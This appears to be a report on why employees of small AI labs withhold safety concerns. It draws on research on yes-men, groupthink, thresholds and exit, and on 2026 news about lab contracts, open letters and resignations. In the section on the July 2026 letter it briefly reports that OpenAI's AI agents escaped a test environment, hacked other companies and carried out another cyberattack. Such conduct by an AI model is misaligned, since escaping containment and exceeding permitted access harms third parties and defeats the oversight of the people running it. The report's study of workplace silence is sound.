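An employee can also raise a concern but understate the danger. *A Theory of Yes Men* (Prendergast, 1993) explains why a competent worker might do this even under a reasonable boss. In the paper's model, the manager cannot see the truth directly, so he judges the worker's report by comparing it with his own findings. The worker does best by predicting those findings and reporting something close to them.

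Suppose a founder asks an engineer how likely users are to get past the new model's safeguards within a month. He plans to make his own estimate later, and will think better of her if hers is close to it. Her tests suggest 20 per cent.

1. If she has no idea what the founder thinks, her best guess at what he will find is what she found. She reports 20 per cent. The comparison works well here, because it rewards her for testing carefully.
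2. Now suppose she has heard him say at lunch that the risk is about 4 per cent. He may have been speaking loosely, so in predicting his eventual figure she gives his remark three quarters of the weight and her own tests one quarter.
3. Her best guess is now 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 20 = 8, so she reports 8 per cent. If the founders would postpone the release for any risk of 10 per cent or more, they now go ahead.

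If her tests had suggested 40 per cent, she would have reported 13 per cent, so a 20-point difference in her findings would have reached the founder as a 5-point difference. If two colleagues had run similar tests and heard the same remark, the founder would have received three reports of about 8 per cent and might well have treated them as independent confirmation.

If the founder knew exactly what she had heard and how much weight she gave it, he could work backwards: (8 − 3) / 0.25 = 20. In practice he won't know either of these things, and he may not even remember the lunch.

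The weights here are invented and Prendergast's paper is theoretical, so neither shows how common such shading is. According to the theory, shading is possible because employees know what the boss thinks. Most engineers in a company of 5,000 people can only guess at the chief executive's view of a particular risk, but everyone at the example lab has heard the boss's view several times.

Rewarding employees less for agreeing with their boss would make their reports more honest, but Prendergast pointed out that it would also weaken their incentive to find things out. A founder could instead collect written estimates from employees before giving his opinion, though this works only for questions on which his view isn't already obvious.

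### Founders who doubt themselves

Self-doubt, like overconfidence, can make leaders poor listeners. In a workplace study reported in *Managing to Stay in the Dark* (2014), Nathanael Fast, Ethan Burris and Caroline Bartel found that managers who doubted they could do what people expect of a manager asked for less input, and that their employees spoke up less.

In a follow-up experiment, Fast and colleagues made some participants feel less capable as managers. Those participants asked for less input, thought worse of an employee who spoke up, and were less willing to act on the employee's suggestions. The researchers traced this to ego defensiveness, meaning that the participants were protecting a threatened view of themselves.

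This need not conflict with See and colleagues, who blamed too much confidence, because the two studies measured different kinds of confidence. A researcher who starts a lab may be very sure of his judgment about models but quite unsure whether he is any good at running a company, especially if he has never managed anyone. He may then think a warning is wrong because he trusts his own judgment, and also resent it because he doubts himself as a manager.

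Telling a founder who is both overconfident and insecure that he is probably mistaken could correct his overconfidence but worsen his insecurity. An engineer might do better by presenting her result as something the lab's testing was meant to catch, so that the founder can see hearing about it as a success. This suggestion is a guess based on the two findings, and it puts the burden of managing the founder's feelings on the person with less power.

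### Flat companies with informal rulers

Many young companies try to avoid these problems by having few titles and letting people organize their own work. Einola and colleagues followed a technology company where people managed themselves, but some became freer to speak up than others, and the company developed what the researchers describe as a toxic culture. People with well-defined, respected jobs could be candid at little risk, while others learned that their knowledge was not valued.

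The same could happen at the example lab. Suppose that ten of the thirteen employees build models and three handle operations, customer support and testing. If the founders admire model builders, a customer support employee's warning that people are misusing the product may sound to them like a complaint from someone who doesn't understand the technology. People at the company consider it completely open, and she can speak without being punished. But she may stop raising the problem after the third time, which is acquiescent silence.

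Einola and colleagues argue that preventing such a culture requires addressing the inequality between groups, so inviting everyone to be frank is not enough.

The political scientist Jo Freeman described a related problem in *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an early-1970s essay about women's groups that had rejected formal leaders. She argued that a group without an official structure still has an unofficial one, usually made up of friends who talk outside meetings. Because nobody appointed these people, nobody can hold them responsible or remove them. Newcomers don't know how the group makes decisions, and may not realize that the unofficial structure exists.

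Flat companies can work the same way. The games company Valve told new employees that nobody there had a boss, but Jeri Ellsworth, an engineer it dismissed in 2013, later described a hidden layer of powerful managers. This is only one account, from someone with reason to be unhappy. In a lab with two founders, the hidden layer is easier to find, but there may be a third person whom the founders always consult before they decide. An employee who doesn't know this may take her concern to the wrong person, or raise it in a meeting after the real decision has been made.

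Tost and colleagues found that only formal leaders silenced their teams, but this may not hold for teams with a longer history. The teams they studied had no history and were together for only about an hour. After a year of working together, people know very well whose views matter, whether or not that person has a formal title.

### Decisions in a company-wide chat

A former employee's account of Elon Musk's xAI, a much larger company than the example lab, shows what direct access to a founder can look like. The employee told The Verge, in *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* (2026), that many decisions about what to ship took place in a company-wide group chat that included Musk. The same person said that "Safety is a dead org at xAI," that the company had let its safety team go, and that little safety review remained beyond basic filters.

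The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reports a second former employee's claim that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and pushed for a less restricted model. Both people spoke anonymously after leaving, so these are allegations that may reflect grievances.

According to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI's Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026), Musk told employees at a meeting that "What matters is velocity and acceleration" and then published the meeting on X. By then Jimmy Ba, the co-founder who had led research and safety, was leaving. An employee who wants to delay a release now knows that she will be arguing against the founder's stated priority. Musk's remarks are only partial evidence that employees hold back concerns, because a company can value speed and still take warnings seriously.

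A chat like this lets any employee warn the person who decides directly, without a manager softening the message, and everyone else can see that the warning was given. But it also makes objecting harder, because an employee who disagrees has to contradict the boss in front of the entire company, which breaks one of the unspoken rules that Detert and Edmondson identified. If Musk has already given an opinion in the chat, Prendergast's theory predicts that later estimates will move towards it. And if he replied to even one objection with irritation, hundreds of people would see it and learn to expect the same if they objected.

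### Whether being close to the founder helps

The best argument that small labs are safer places to speak is that everyone can reach the founder. Morrison and Milliken expected more silence in tall hierarchies. For example, if a warning must pass through two managers who each have a 70 per cent chance of passing it on, it reaches the top 49 per cent of the time. At the example lab, every warning someone gives reaches a founder, who can also ask questions immediately, before the details get lost.

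But closeness reduces only some of these difficulties. The employees Milliken and colleagues interviewed attributed their silence more often to fear of a damaged relationship or a negative label than to a distant supervisor. Those fears could easily be worse in a lab where an engineer cannot transfer to another team and eats lunch every day with the founder, who also decides whether she keeps her job.

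Access to the founder makes it easier for an employee to deliver a warning, but it doesn't necessarily raise p, her chance of changing the decision, or lower r, her chance of being punished for speaking up. Both depend on how the founder reacts. A small lab should therefore be a better place to raise concerns than a large company if the founder responds well, but it may be worse if the founder responds badly, because there are fewer other people to go to. Nobody appears to have tested this by comparing how often people raise safety concerns in small and large AI companies.

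Founder control can also help safety. Two founders who take the engineer's result seriously on Thursday can cancel Friday's release in one conversation, while a large company might need several committees to agree. If employees know this, p is much higher. At p = 0.9, with her other numbers unchanged, the engineer's expected gain from speaking is 90 and her expected cost is 10.

Founders can reverse a safety decision as quickly as they make it. If a safety rule exists because a founder believes in it, the founder may drop it after a change of mind, a new competitor or a call from the funder. Founders can order more tests immediately, but they can't ask for a result they don't know exists, so they still depend on someone volunteering it.

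Even a founder known for caution can get distorted reports. If the engineer has heard him say that the risk is probably 60 per cent, then, using the same weights, she will report 50 when her tests suggest 20. Overstating the risk is less dangerous than understating it, but the lab may postpone a release unnecessarily, and the founders may be slower to believe the next warning. A cautious founder therefore has as much reason as a reckless one to ask for the estimate before giving an opinion.

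## Shared belief in the mission and not knowing what colleagues think

Employees can also keep concerns to themselves when the founders have done nothing to discourage them from speaking. People who joined a lab because they believe in its mission may hold back a concern to protect that mission, and people who are worried may wrongly think that nobody else is. In either case, a founder who sincerely wants to hear bad news may not hear any.

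### Protecting the mission

Suppose the engineer joined the example lab because its founders promised to build AI more carefully than anyone else. If she reports that the new model complies with dangerous requests, the lab may miss its release date, the funder may lose patience, and a rival she considers reckless may get ahead. She says nothing because she thinks silence is safer. Her motive is prosocial, but it is harder to argue with than the wish to protect a friend, because she believes she is protecting the whole world.

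Her reasoning has four steps:

1. Somebody will soon build a model this powerful, whatever the lab does.
2. If the lab falls behind, that somebody will be less careful.
3. Raising the concern would set the lab back.
4. So the world is safer if she keeps quiet.

Many people in the industry accept something like the first two steps. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a race in which everyone might be safer if all the labs slowed down, but any lab that slows down alone risks losing. Experts made the same point to Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Steven Sinofsky, a former Microsoft executive, was unimpressed and wrote, "It is their company. They could just stop" (quoted in The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*).

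An example with invented numbers shows what must be true for the argument to hold. In this example, fixing the engineer's problem takes time, which makes the rival more likely to lead.

| | She stays silent | She speaks |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the rival leads | 30% | 40% |
| Chance of disaster if the lab leads | 10% | 8% |
| Chance of disaster if the rival leads | 15% | 15% |
| Overall chance of disaster | 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 15 = 11.5% | 0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 15 = 10.8% |

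Speaking is safer here even though it helps a worse rival. Silence would be safer only if her warning raised the rival's chance of leading above 50 per cent, which is unlikely from one delayed release at a company of fifteen people. But if the fix only cut the lab's own risk from 10 to 9.5 per cent, the overall risk after speaking would be 11.7 per cent, and silence would be slightly safer. The argument for silence is therefore sound when the problem is small, the delay greatly improves the rival's chance of leading, and the rival is much worse.

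Even then, it is mostly an argument about delay, and telling a founder takes five minutes and delays nothing. The founders can then weigh the danger against the competition, which they probably know more about than she does. The argument rarely justifies keeping the danger from them, though it may justify their decision to release the model anyway, or her decision not to call a journalist.

The argument that delay helps reckless rivals can excuse anything if nobody can name a finding bad enough to outweigh it. If employees assume that every rival is reckless and every delay is fatal, they will reach the same conclusion about a minor bug as about a model that helps people make biological weapons. They can guard against this by writing down, before the tests, which results would justify a delay. The rival's staff can also make the same argument about them. And the lab's claim to be more careful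 depends on people reporting dangers, so each warning they suppress for the mission makes that claim less true.

We do not know how often AI staff reason this way. Brookings' *Researchers United?*, a commentary by a venture capitalist who invests in AI, suggests that some may worry that having more power would slow their company down in a race for survival. But it mainly argues that skilled AI researchers can push back against their employers because they are so scarce, and that they often do. Belief in the mission can also make people speak up, because someone who joined to prevent a catastrophe places a high value on preventing one, which makes b larger in the earlier calculation.

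### Hiring people who agree

The same commentary mentions an urge at some AI labs to hire only "true believers", who will be less critical. A small lab has good reasons to want people who share its goal, but problems start when founders also select for agreement with their plan.

Suppose one in five qualified candidates doubts the example lab's approach to safety. If the founders ignored such doubts when hiring, there would be a 95 per cent chance that at least one of their thirteen employees was a doubter, and a 77 per cent chance that at least two were. If interviews screened out three quarters of the doubters, those chances would fall to 55 and 18 per cent. The lab would probably still have a doubter, but that person would probably be the only one.

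### How denial spreads

Someone who badly wants the mission to succeed may stop seeing the danger. In *Groupthink* (2013), the economist Roland Bénabou modelled people whose present happiness depends partly on expecting a good future, so bad news hurts as soon as they accept it. They can feel better for a while by ignoring the news, but they then make worse decisions.

A simplified version, again with invented numbers, shows how one person's denial affects colleagues. An employee at the example lab who accepts that the model is dangerous suffers dread of 2, plus 0.5 for each colleague who ignores the danger, because those colleagues make a bad outcome worse. If she ignores the danger herself, she avoids the dread but suffers a loss of 6 later through her own mistakes.

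- If all twelve colleagues face the facts, her dread is only 2, so she faces them too.
- If all twelve ignore the danger, her dread would be 2 + 12 × 0.5 = 8, so she ignores it as well.
- The balance tips when more than eight colleagues are in denial.

The same thirteen people, with the same evidence, could therefore settle into either realism or denial. Founders have more influence than employees because they control the release. If each founder's denial adds 2.5 to an employee's dread, two founders in denial raise it to 7, and each employee joins them in denial even if no other employee has. Bénabou found the same pattern in hierarchies, where both realism and delusion spread from leaders to subordinates.

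Denial spreads in this way only when it harms other people. If persistence might save a struggling project, colleagues who ignore the odds and keep working improve everyone's prospects, which makes the truth easier to face. Bénabou used this difference to distinguish good morale from groupthink. A young lab needs morale to attempt anything hard, but its members may not be able to tell it from groupthink.

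An employee who has talked herself out of a concern no longer has one to withhold, so inviting her to speak up will achieve nothing. She may also resent a colleague who reminds her of the danger, because that brings back the dread. The model shows that this could happen in a group of sensible people, but not how often it happens in AI labs.

### Thinking that one is alone

In other groups, everyone sees the danger, but nobody knows that the others do. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance, in which most members privately reject a view but wrongly believe that most of the others accept it. At the release meeting, each of the thirteen employees sees that the other twelve look calm and decides that her own worry must be excessive. Because she looks calm too, she reassures the others.

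Deborah Prentice and Dale Miller showed the effect among Princeton students in *Pluralistic Ignorance and Alcohol Use on Campus* (1993). On average, the students were less comfortable with campus drinking than they believed other students to be. James Westphal and Michael Bednar studied a setting closer to a release meeting in *Pluralistic Ignorance in Corporate Boards* (2005). They found that outside directors of American companies underestimated how many fellow directors shared their doubts about the company's strategy, which made them less likely to voice those doubts.

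When a lab hires people who agree with its mission, employees are more likely to assume wrongly that no one shares their concerns, because it is reasonable to guess that everyone else there believes in the mission. But many people who stay silent know that others share their concerns, as most of those in Milliken's interviews did, and often lack someone to speak up first.

### Who goes first

The sociologist Mark Granovetter analysed this problem in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978). A person's threshold is the number of others who must act before she will. Suppose the thirteen employees of the example lab have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 12. The person with threshold 0 objects to the release without waiting for anyone. The person with threshold 1 then objects, followed by the person with threshold 2, and so on until all thirteen have spoken.

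If the only change is that the person with threshold 1 now needs to hear two objections first, the first employee still speaks. Nobody follows, because everyone else is waiting for at least two objections.

| Thresholds | Average threshold | People who speak |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 … 12 | 6.00 | 13 |
| 0, 2, 2, 3 … 12 | 6.08 | 1 |

The two groups are almost equally worried, but the founders face a revolt in the first case and hear from one person who looks like a crank in the second. The number of objections is therefore a poor measure of how worried people are.

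A small lab is especially vulnerable to such accidents. In a company with a hundred people at each threshold from 0 to 12, the first hundred objections would meet everyone else's threshold, so one person's extra caution would make no difference. Pluralistic ignorance makes the problem worse, because a person who thinks she is alone will probably want to see more people speak before she does.

### The letter of July 2026

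Employees of leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had escaped a test environment and hacked other companies. The employees asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of frontier AI development, but did not ask any company to slow down immediately.

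Bloomberg first reported that the letter was circulating, according to The Next Web, and more than 1,100 people had signed by the end of the first day. Someone unwilling to sign first but willing to join a thousand others could therefore sign almost at once. The website kept accepting signatures, and Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 by 2 August.

Signers could choose whether to appear by name. *Pacing the Frontier — signatories and comments* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the first day's list, has 867 names and 267 anonymous entries. The anonymous entries still show the signer's employer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta appear near the top.

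Some signers mainly wanted to show one another where they stood. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote that the letter "helps establish common knowledge", meaning that people know something and also know that the others know it. Jeff Klingner, an engineer at Google, thought people in different labs and countries could coordinate once they saw that the others also wanted to slow down.

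The letter's careful wording helped too. The blogger thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* that people could sign if they only wanted to prepare for a slowdown, without agreeing that it was time for one or how bad the risks were. One Anthropic signer commented that the current pace was not yet dangerous, while another called the industry's goal "insane and suicidal" without international controls. The number of signatures shows support for a modest request but is weak evidence of how frightened the signers were.

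Critics suspected large companies of trying to keep out competitors. O'Callahan (2026) replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed the statement because he agreed with it, and that he believed every signer he knew was sincere.

The letter is weaker evidence that staff will defy their bosses, because OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the wording. Meta is a better test. The company declined to comment, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), and its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, attacked rival labs' talk as "overwhelmingly filled with doom" on the day the letter came out. Even so, 62 Meta employees were among the first signers.

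It is also unclear whether the concern had been hidden from colleagues. An anonymous Anthropic signer wrote that people inside the companies were already debating whether AI would advance itself beyond human control in two years or in four, and that outsiders didn't realize this. If so, the letter mainly informed people outside the labs, and perhaps employees of one lab about views at another. Most employees' views remain unknown. thezvi reproduces an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that 9.8 per cent of employees signed at Anthropic, 3.3 per cent at OpenAI and 1.9 per cent at Google and its AI lab DeepMind. The others may have disagreed, been afraid, or never seen the letter.

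The idea of pacing then spread quickly. In early September, the lead sponsors of three state AI safety laws called on the labs to agree on a pacing framework, in a statement on the New York State Assembly's website (2026). Hendrix (2026) reported in *'Pace the Frontier,' They Say. But Who Sets the Pace?* that Amodei published an essay called "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September, amid news of more AI misuse and another cyberattack by OpenAI's agents. Those events may have done more than the letter to change people's minds.

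In early October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, including Jasmine Wang, who had signed by name and who, the three say, coined the term "pacing". They allege that OpenAI punished them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers. OpenAI denies this and told reporters that the three had mishandled sensitive information, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). NPR's report does not link Wang's dismissal to her signature.

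### Why fifteen people cannot hide in the same way

All but 18 of the 1,134 first-day signatories worked at Anthropic, OpenAI, Google or Meta. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) notes that staff of younger, venture-backed labs such as Thinking Machines and Inherent also signed. But Inherent's signatories included its chief executive and chief scientist, so a junior colleague who joined them risked little.

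An anonymous signer from Anthropic could be any of more than 5,000 people, but one from the example lab would be easy to trace because only thirteen people work there. The organizers could leave out the employer's name, but then the founders would not learn that anyone in their lab was worried.

A letter for the whole industry also has to be about something the whole industry knows. The engineer can sign a statement that AI is moving too fast, but signing it won't inform the founders that their new model fails in the middle of a long coding task. Only her colleagues could join her in that warning, and perhaps two of them have seen the result.

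The thirteen do have the chance to find out in an afternoon what they all think. One private conversation might be enough to turn a threshold of 2 back into a threshold of 1. But somebody has to start that conversation without knowing whether the colleague she asks is also worried or will mention it to a founder.

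## Equity, contracts and the choice to leave

Even if the engineer learns that her colleagues share her worry, she still has to consider what she could lose by speaking up. So far this report has used an invented number for that loss. At an AI company, much of the loss would be money, and she can estimate how much.

### What an engineer has to lose

Startups usually pay staff partly in equity, meaning shares or rights to shares. Employees earn it gradually, which is called vesting. Employees who leave or lose their jobs normally keep what has vested and forfeit the rest.

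Suppose investors value the example lab at $1 billion, and the founders granted the engineer 0.5 per cent of it, vesting over four years. The grant is worth $5 million. After one year she has earned a quarter of it, so $3.75 million is still unvested. These sums are before tax and dilution, which is the fall in her percentage when the company issues new shares. Many companies also have a "cliff", so nothing vests during the first year.

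| Time at the lab | Vested | Lost if she leaves or is fired |
|---|---|---|
| 11 months | $0 | $5 million |
| 1 year | $1.25 million | $3.75 million |
| 2 years | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| 3 years | $3.75 million | $1.25 million |
| 4 years | $5 million | $0 |

If, after one year, she thinks a warning would have a 5 per cent chance of getting her fired, her expected loss from giving it is 0.05 × $3.75 million, or $187,500. Newcomers have the most unvested equity to lose, and companies often make further grants so that experienced staff have some too.

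Employees of a private company can remain dependent on it after their shares vest, because they can sell only when the company allows it. Andrew Ho, a researcher who left OpenAI in July 2026, told Roytburg (*'I'm just stuck'*, 2026) that he had about $700,000 in shares he couldn't sell until after a stock market listing. He was also publicly calling AI labs overvalued at the time, so owning shares doesn't silence everyone.

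Three other conditions of employment make speaking more costly:

- **At-will employment.** Most private-sector employees in the United States work "at will", which means that an employer can dismiss them at any time for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The founders need not show that the engineer did anything wrong. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* notes that most OpenAI staff work on these terms.
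- **Visa dependence.** A foreign engineer may need her employer's sponsorship to stay in the country. Someone on an H-1B, the main American visa for skilled workers, generally has up to 60 days after losing a job to find another sponsor, change status or leave. For her, the penalty could include moving her family abroad.
- **Restrictive contracts.** A non-disclosure agreement forbids sharing confidential information, and a non-disparagement agreement forbids criticism, even if it is true. The first has an obvious legitimate use, since a lab has secrets worth protecting. But the evidence for a safety concern is often confidential too, so an engineer may be able to tell outsiders that she is worried but not why.

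The law limits how far companies can enforce such contracts, and the contracts don't stop the engineer from talking to a founder. But they can still weaken her position inside the lab, because a founder who knows the engineer cannot go to anyone else has one less reason to take her seriously.

### When colleagues would pay too

If postponing Friday's release cut the lab's value by 1 per cent, or $10 million, each employee with a grant like the engineer's would lose $50,000 on paper, and a founder who owned 30 per cent would lose $3 million. The engineer may be willing to give up her own $50,000, but her warning would also cost her twelve colleagues a total of $600,000, and some of them may be counting on that money to buy a house.

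Equity can also encourage caution. If the fault has a 2 per cent chance of destroying the company, releasing the model costs shareholders $20 million on average, twice as much as the delay. Even selfish shareholders should then want to hear the warning. But this applies only to harm that falls on the company. If the model helps a criminal and nobody traces the crime to the lab, the shares keep their value. Employees who expect to sell their shares soon also have less reason to care about a later disaster.

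Experiments suggest that people behave less honestly when they profit together. In *The Collaborative Roots of Corruption* (2015), Ori Weisel and Shaul Shalvi had pairs of people roll dice in private, one after the other, and report the results. Each pair earned money only if its numbers matched. Honest pairs would have matched in one round out of six, but the pairs reported matches in about 80 per cent of rounds. People who rolled both dice alone reported matches in about 55 per cent.

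The shared reward may not be the main cause. Martin Kocher, Simeon Schudy and Lisa Spantig, in *I Lie? We Lie! Why?* (2018), also found that people lied more in groups than alone, but the increase was about the same whether or not members profited from each other's lies. It came mostly from discussion, because members gave one another more arguments for lying than for honesty. If this carries over to AI companies, reducing everyone's equity would not be enough to make people honest in a release meeting. But the experiment differs from such a meeting because participants told active lies for small sums, while keeping quiet about a test result is easier to excuse and could do far more harm.

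### OpenAI's departure agreements

Leaving normally makes speaking out less risky, since a former employee has no job or unvested equity left to lose. But for several years, under OpenAI's contracts, departing staff could lose vested equity they thought they already owned.

In its 2024 exit papers, OpenAI (2024) told resigning employees that they had to sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested units, the company's form of equity. The release included these terms:

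- The employee would not make disparaging statements intended to harm OpenAI's reputation.
- The employee would keep the terms secret from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family, unless the law required otherwise.
- If OpenAI proved a breach, it could take back the equity.
- The employee gave up existing legal claims, including claims about retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed.

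In return, the employee only kept the vested equity. If the engineer had faced these terms after a year, criticizing her former employer would have put her remaining $1.25 million at risk. The secrecy term also prevented current employees from knowing whether former staff kept quiet because they were content or because they had signed.

Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher, resigned from OpenAI in April 2024 and refused to sign its exit agreement. His refusal put at risk equity worth about $2 million, according to TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo*. The journalist Kelsey Piper made the terms public in Vox on 17 May, writing that the agreement barred former employees for life from criticizing OpenAI (quoted in Willison 2024).

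Altman apologized the next day. He said OpenAI had never taken back anyone's vested equity, and that he hadn't known about the provision. Vox then published documents that made it harder to believe he hadn't known. In April 2023, Altman had signed the incorporation papers of the company that held the equity. The papers allowed the company to cancel the vested equity of anyone who didn't sign a release, and to decide who could take part in share sales. Altman may have signed them without reading closely, but he was still responsible for the terms.

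Vox also found that OpenAI had given some people only seven days to sign. When one former employee hired a lawyer and refused, the company stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he could not take part in future share sales, the main way to turn equity into cash. OpenAI never took back any equity, but the threat was enough to get most people to sign.

On 23 May, OpenAI told former employees that it had not cancelled any vested units and would not, whether or not they had signed. According to NBC Los Angeles (2024), the company also dropped the non-disparagement promise from its standard exit papers and released former staff from it unless the promise was mutual. Vox pointed out that OpenAI had not yet committed to letting critics take part in share sales.

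### The "Right to Warn" letter and the complaint

Twelve days later, on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They argued that ordinary whistleblower protection covers illegal acts, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. They asked companies to accept four principles:

1. No agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and no retaliation through vested equity.
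2. An anonymous way to take concerns to the board, regulators and an independent expert organization.
3. A culture in which staff can criticize openly, as long as they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against people who publicly share confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

The fourth principle is the most contentious, because it leaves the employee to judge when the other channels have failed. A company could reasonably worry that an employee acting in good faith would publish security details. The signers partly addressed this concern by agreeing to use an adequate anonymous process first, once one existed.

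All four signers who still worked at OpenAI were anonymous, as were two former employees, even though the company had just promised not to enforce most of the old agreements. The six may have distrusted the promise or feared for their careers.

In July 2024, lawyers for one or more anonymous whistleblowers disclosed that they had complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) about OpenAI's agreements with its staff. They alleged that the agreements required staff to get the company's consent before giving confidential information to federal authorities, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024). The agreements also allegedly made staff give up payments that Congress intended as a reward for reporting. The lawyers wanted the SEC to inspect the contracts, fine OpenAI for each improper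 one and make it inform all past and present staff of their rights.

The exit papers support these allegations only in part. The release expressly allowed former employees to give information to any state or federal agency, but it required them to waive any money an agency might recover for them. The complaint also covered other agreements. OpenAI maintained that it had never tried to stop staff from talking to regulators. Senator Charles Grassley (2024) wrote to Altman on 1 August to ask whether the company had removed the restrictive terms and how often staff had asked permission to contact federal authorities. The SEC does not appear to have announced any finding.

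### What companies' contracts contain now

Most of the recent information comes from the companies themselves. In answers collected by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, OpenAI said that its confidentiality terms could limit some public disclosures but not reports to regulators, and that it used non-disparagement terms only where they were mutual. Google DeepMind also reported clauses that limit only public disclosure, and Anthropic appears to have said that its agreements contain no terms that could deter safety disclosures.

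Anthropic used non-disparagement terms in standard severance agreements until 2024, though it never tied them to vested equity. In *Neel Nanda's Shortform*, Nanda quotes a mutual non-disparagement clause from his exit agreement with Anthropic. The clause made an exception for legally protected disclosures, and Nanda writes that the company offered to pay for a lawyer of his choice.

Meta has gone further in enforcing such a promise. Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former policy director, faced a $50,000 fine each time she breached an order not to disparage the company, according to a British member of parliament cited in a second review by the Future of Life Institute (2025). Meta replied that she had signed voluntarily. Her dispute was not about AI safety, but Meta's AI staff can learn about it from the news.

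OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) says staff are always free to report to an outside authority without notifying the company. It also lists leaks to the media as misconduct. An employee can therefore take a safety concern to a regulator, but may lose her job and any unvested equity if she takes confidential evidence to a journalist.

Nobody appears to have collected the contracts of small AI labs. A lab of fifteen people may copy a lawyer's template, and its founders may not know what is in it.

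### Leaving instead of speaking

An employee who finds it too risky to speak up can leave. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), Hirschman asked how the chance to leave an organization affects people's willingness to complain about it. One of his examples was the Nigerian railway, which stayed bad even though trucks competed with it. The customers who cared most about good service switched to trucks. The railway could do without their money because the state supported it, and it lost the people most likely to complain.

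Good outside jobs can also keep safety concerns unvoiced at an AI lab. If a rival offers similar work and replaces her unvested equity, an engineer who is worried about a model can leave without having an awkward conversation about it. The lab still releases the model, and the founders may think she left for the money.

Her departure also affects those who stay. In the earlier threshold example, all thirteen employees spoke because one was willing to object first. If that person resigns quietly instead, none of the remaining twelve speaks, because each is waiting for someone else to go first.

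Something like this may have happened at OpenAI in 2024. Kokotajlo said in *Exodus at OpenAI* (Goldman, 2024) that only about 16 of roughly 30 people working on the safety of future, more powerful AI were left. He thought those who left had not coordinated and were "individually giving up". This is one former employee's estimate, and he couldn't speak for everyone's reasons. Some complained loudly as they left, including Jan Leike, who had co-led the team.

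Hirschman also argued that the possibility of leaving can make complaints more effective if the threat is credible. Suppose that losing the engineer would cut the example lab's value by 3 per cent, or $30 million, while postponing the release would cost $10 million. If the founders see a 50 per cent chance that she'll resign over the release, ignoring her costs them $15 million on average, so they should postpone. If they see only a 10 per cent chance, ignoring her costs $3 million on average, so they should go ahead.

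The founders know that she would forfeit $3.75 million by leaving, which makes the lower figure more likely. Her unvested equity therefore gives her more to lose by speaking and makes her threat to leave less believable. A good outside offer can make the threat believable again. Employees can also threaten to leave together, as most of OpenAI's staff did during its board crisis in November 2023.

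Loyalty partly determines whether a person with a good alternative uses it as a threat or just takes it. In Hirschman's account, loyal members put off leaving and first try to improve the organization. But he thought that if an organization could harm everyone, its members would suffer the harm even after leaving, so they may stay in the hope of preventing the worst and find it harder to leave as things deteriorate. Kokotajlo told Goldman that he had considered resigning before the board crisis and should have done it then.

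### Quiet and loud resignations

By 11 February 2026, six of xAI's twelve founders had left, five of them within a year. *X-odus* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, and Jimmy Ba, who led research and safety, announced their departures within about a day of each other. Ba publicly thanked Musk and promised to stay close "as a friend of the team." Greg Yang had left in January for health reasons.

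These founders could easily find work or money elsewhere, so their public silence is weak evidence that people leave instead of speaking up. But they may have argued with Musk in private, or had no safety concerns. xAI had just merged with SpaceX, which was preparing to sell shares to the public, so anyone who kept equity had a financial reason not to criticize the company publicly. Outsiders don't know what equity the founders kept or what agreements they signed.

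When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in early September 2026, he posted on X accusing the company and OpenAI, where he had worked before, of "gambling with our lives". Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with parts of his post (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science, put the chance that AI kills everyone within ten years at more than 10 per cent. Coxon's exit led people who stayed to speak, the opposite of what happened in the case of the Nigerian railway. But both colleagues were team leaders at a company that discusses such risks openly, so their example is weak evidence of what junior staff elsewhere would dare to do.

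Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months, and his equity would have begun to vest after six. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. Money cannot fully explain his criticism, because he also criticized OpenAI, in which he still owned equity. He said that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety, but that he feared what the race would lead it to do. He could therefore warn about the industry's direction without revealing anything confidential, whereas the engineer at the example lab would have to describe a test result.

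His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to *'Gambling with our lives'* (Huamani, 2026), partly because he had just left one of the best-known AI companies in the world. Few people would notice a resignation from a lab of fifteen, but the founders would, because they would be losing one of only thirteen employees. The engineer therefore probably has more to gain from telling them privately that she might leave than from resigning publicly.

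## Why a small organization has few independent people to tell

An engineer who doesn't want to resign or confront the founders can still warn them anonymously, or tell someone who doesn't depend on them. Both are harder in a lab of fifteen people than in a large company.

### Guessing who spoke

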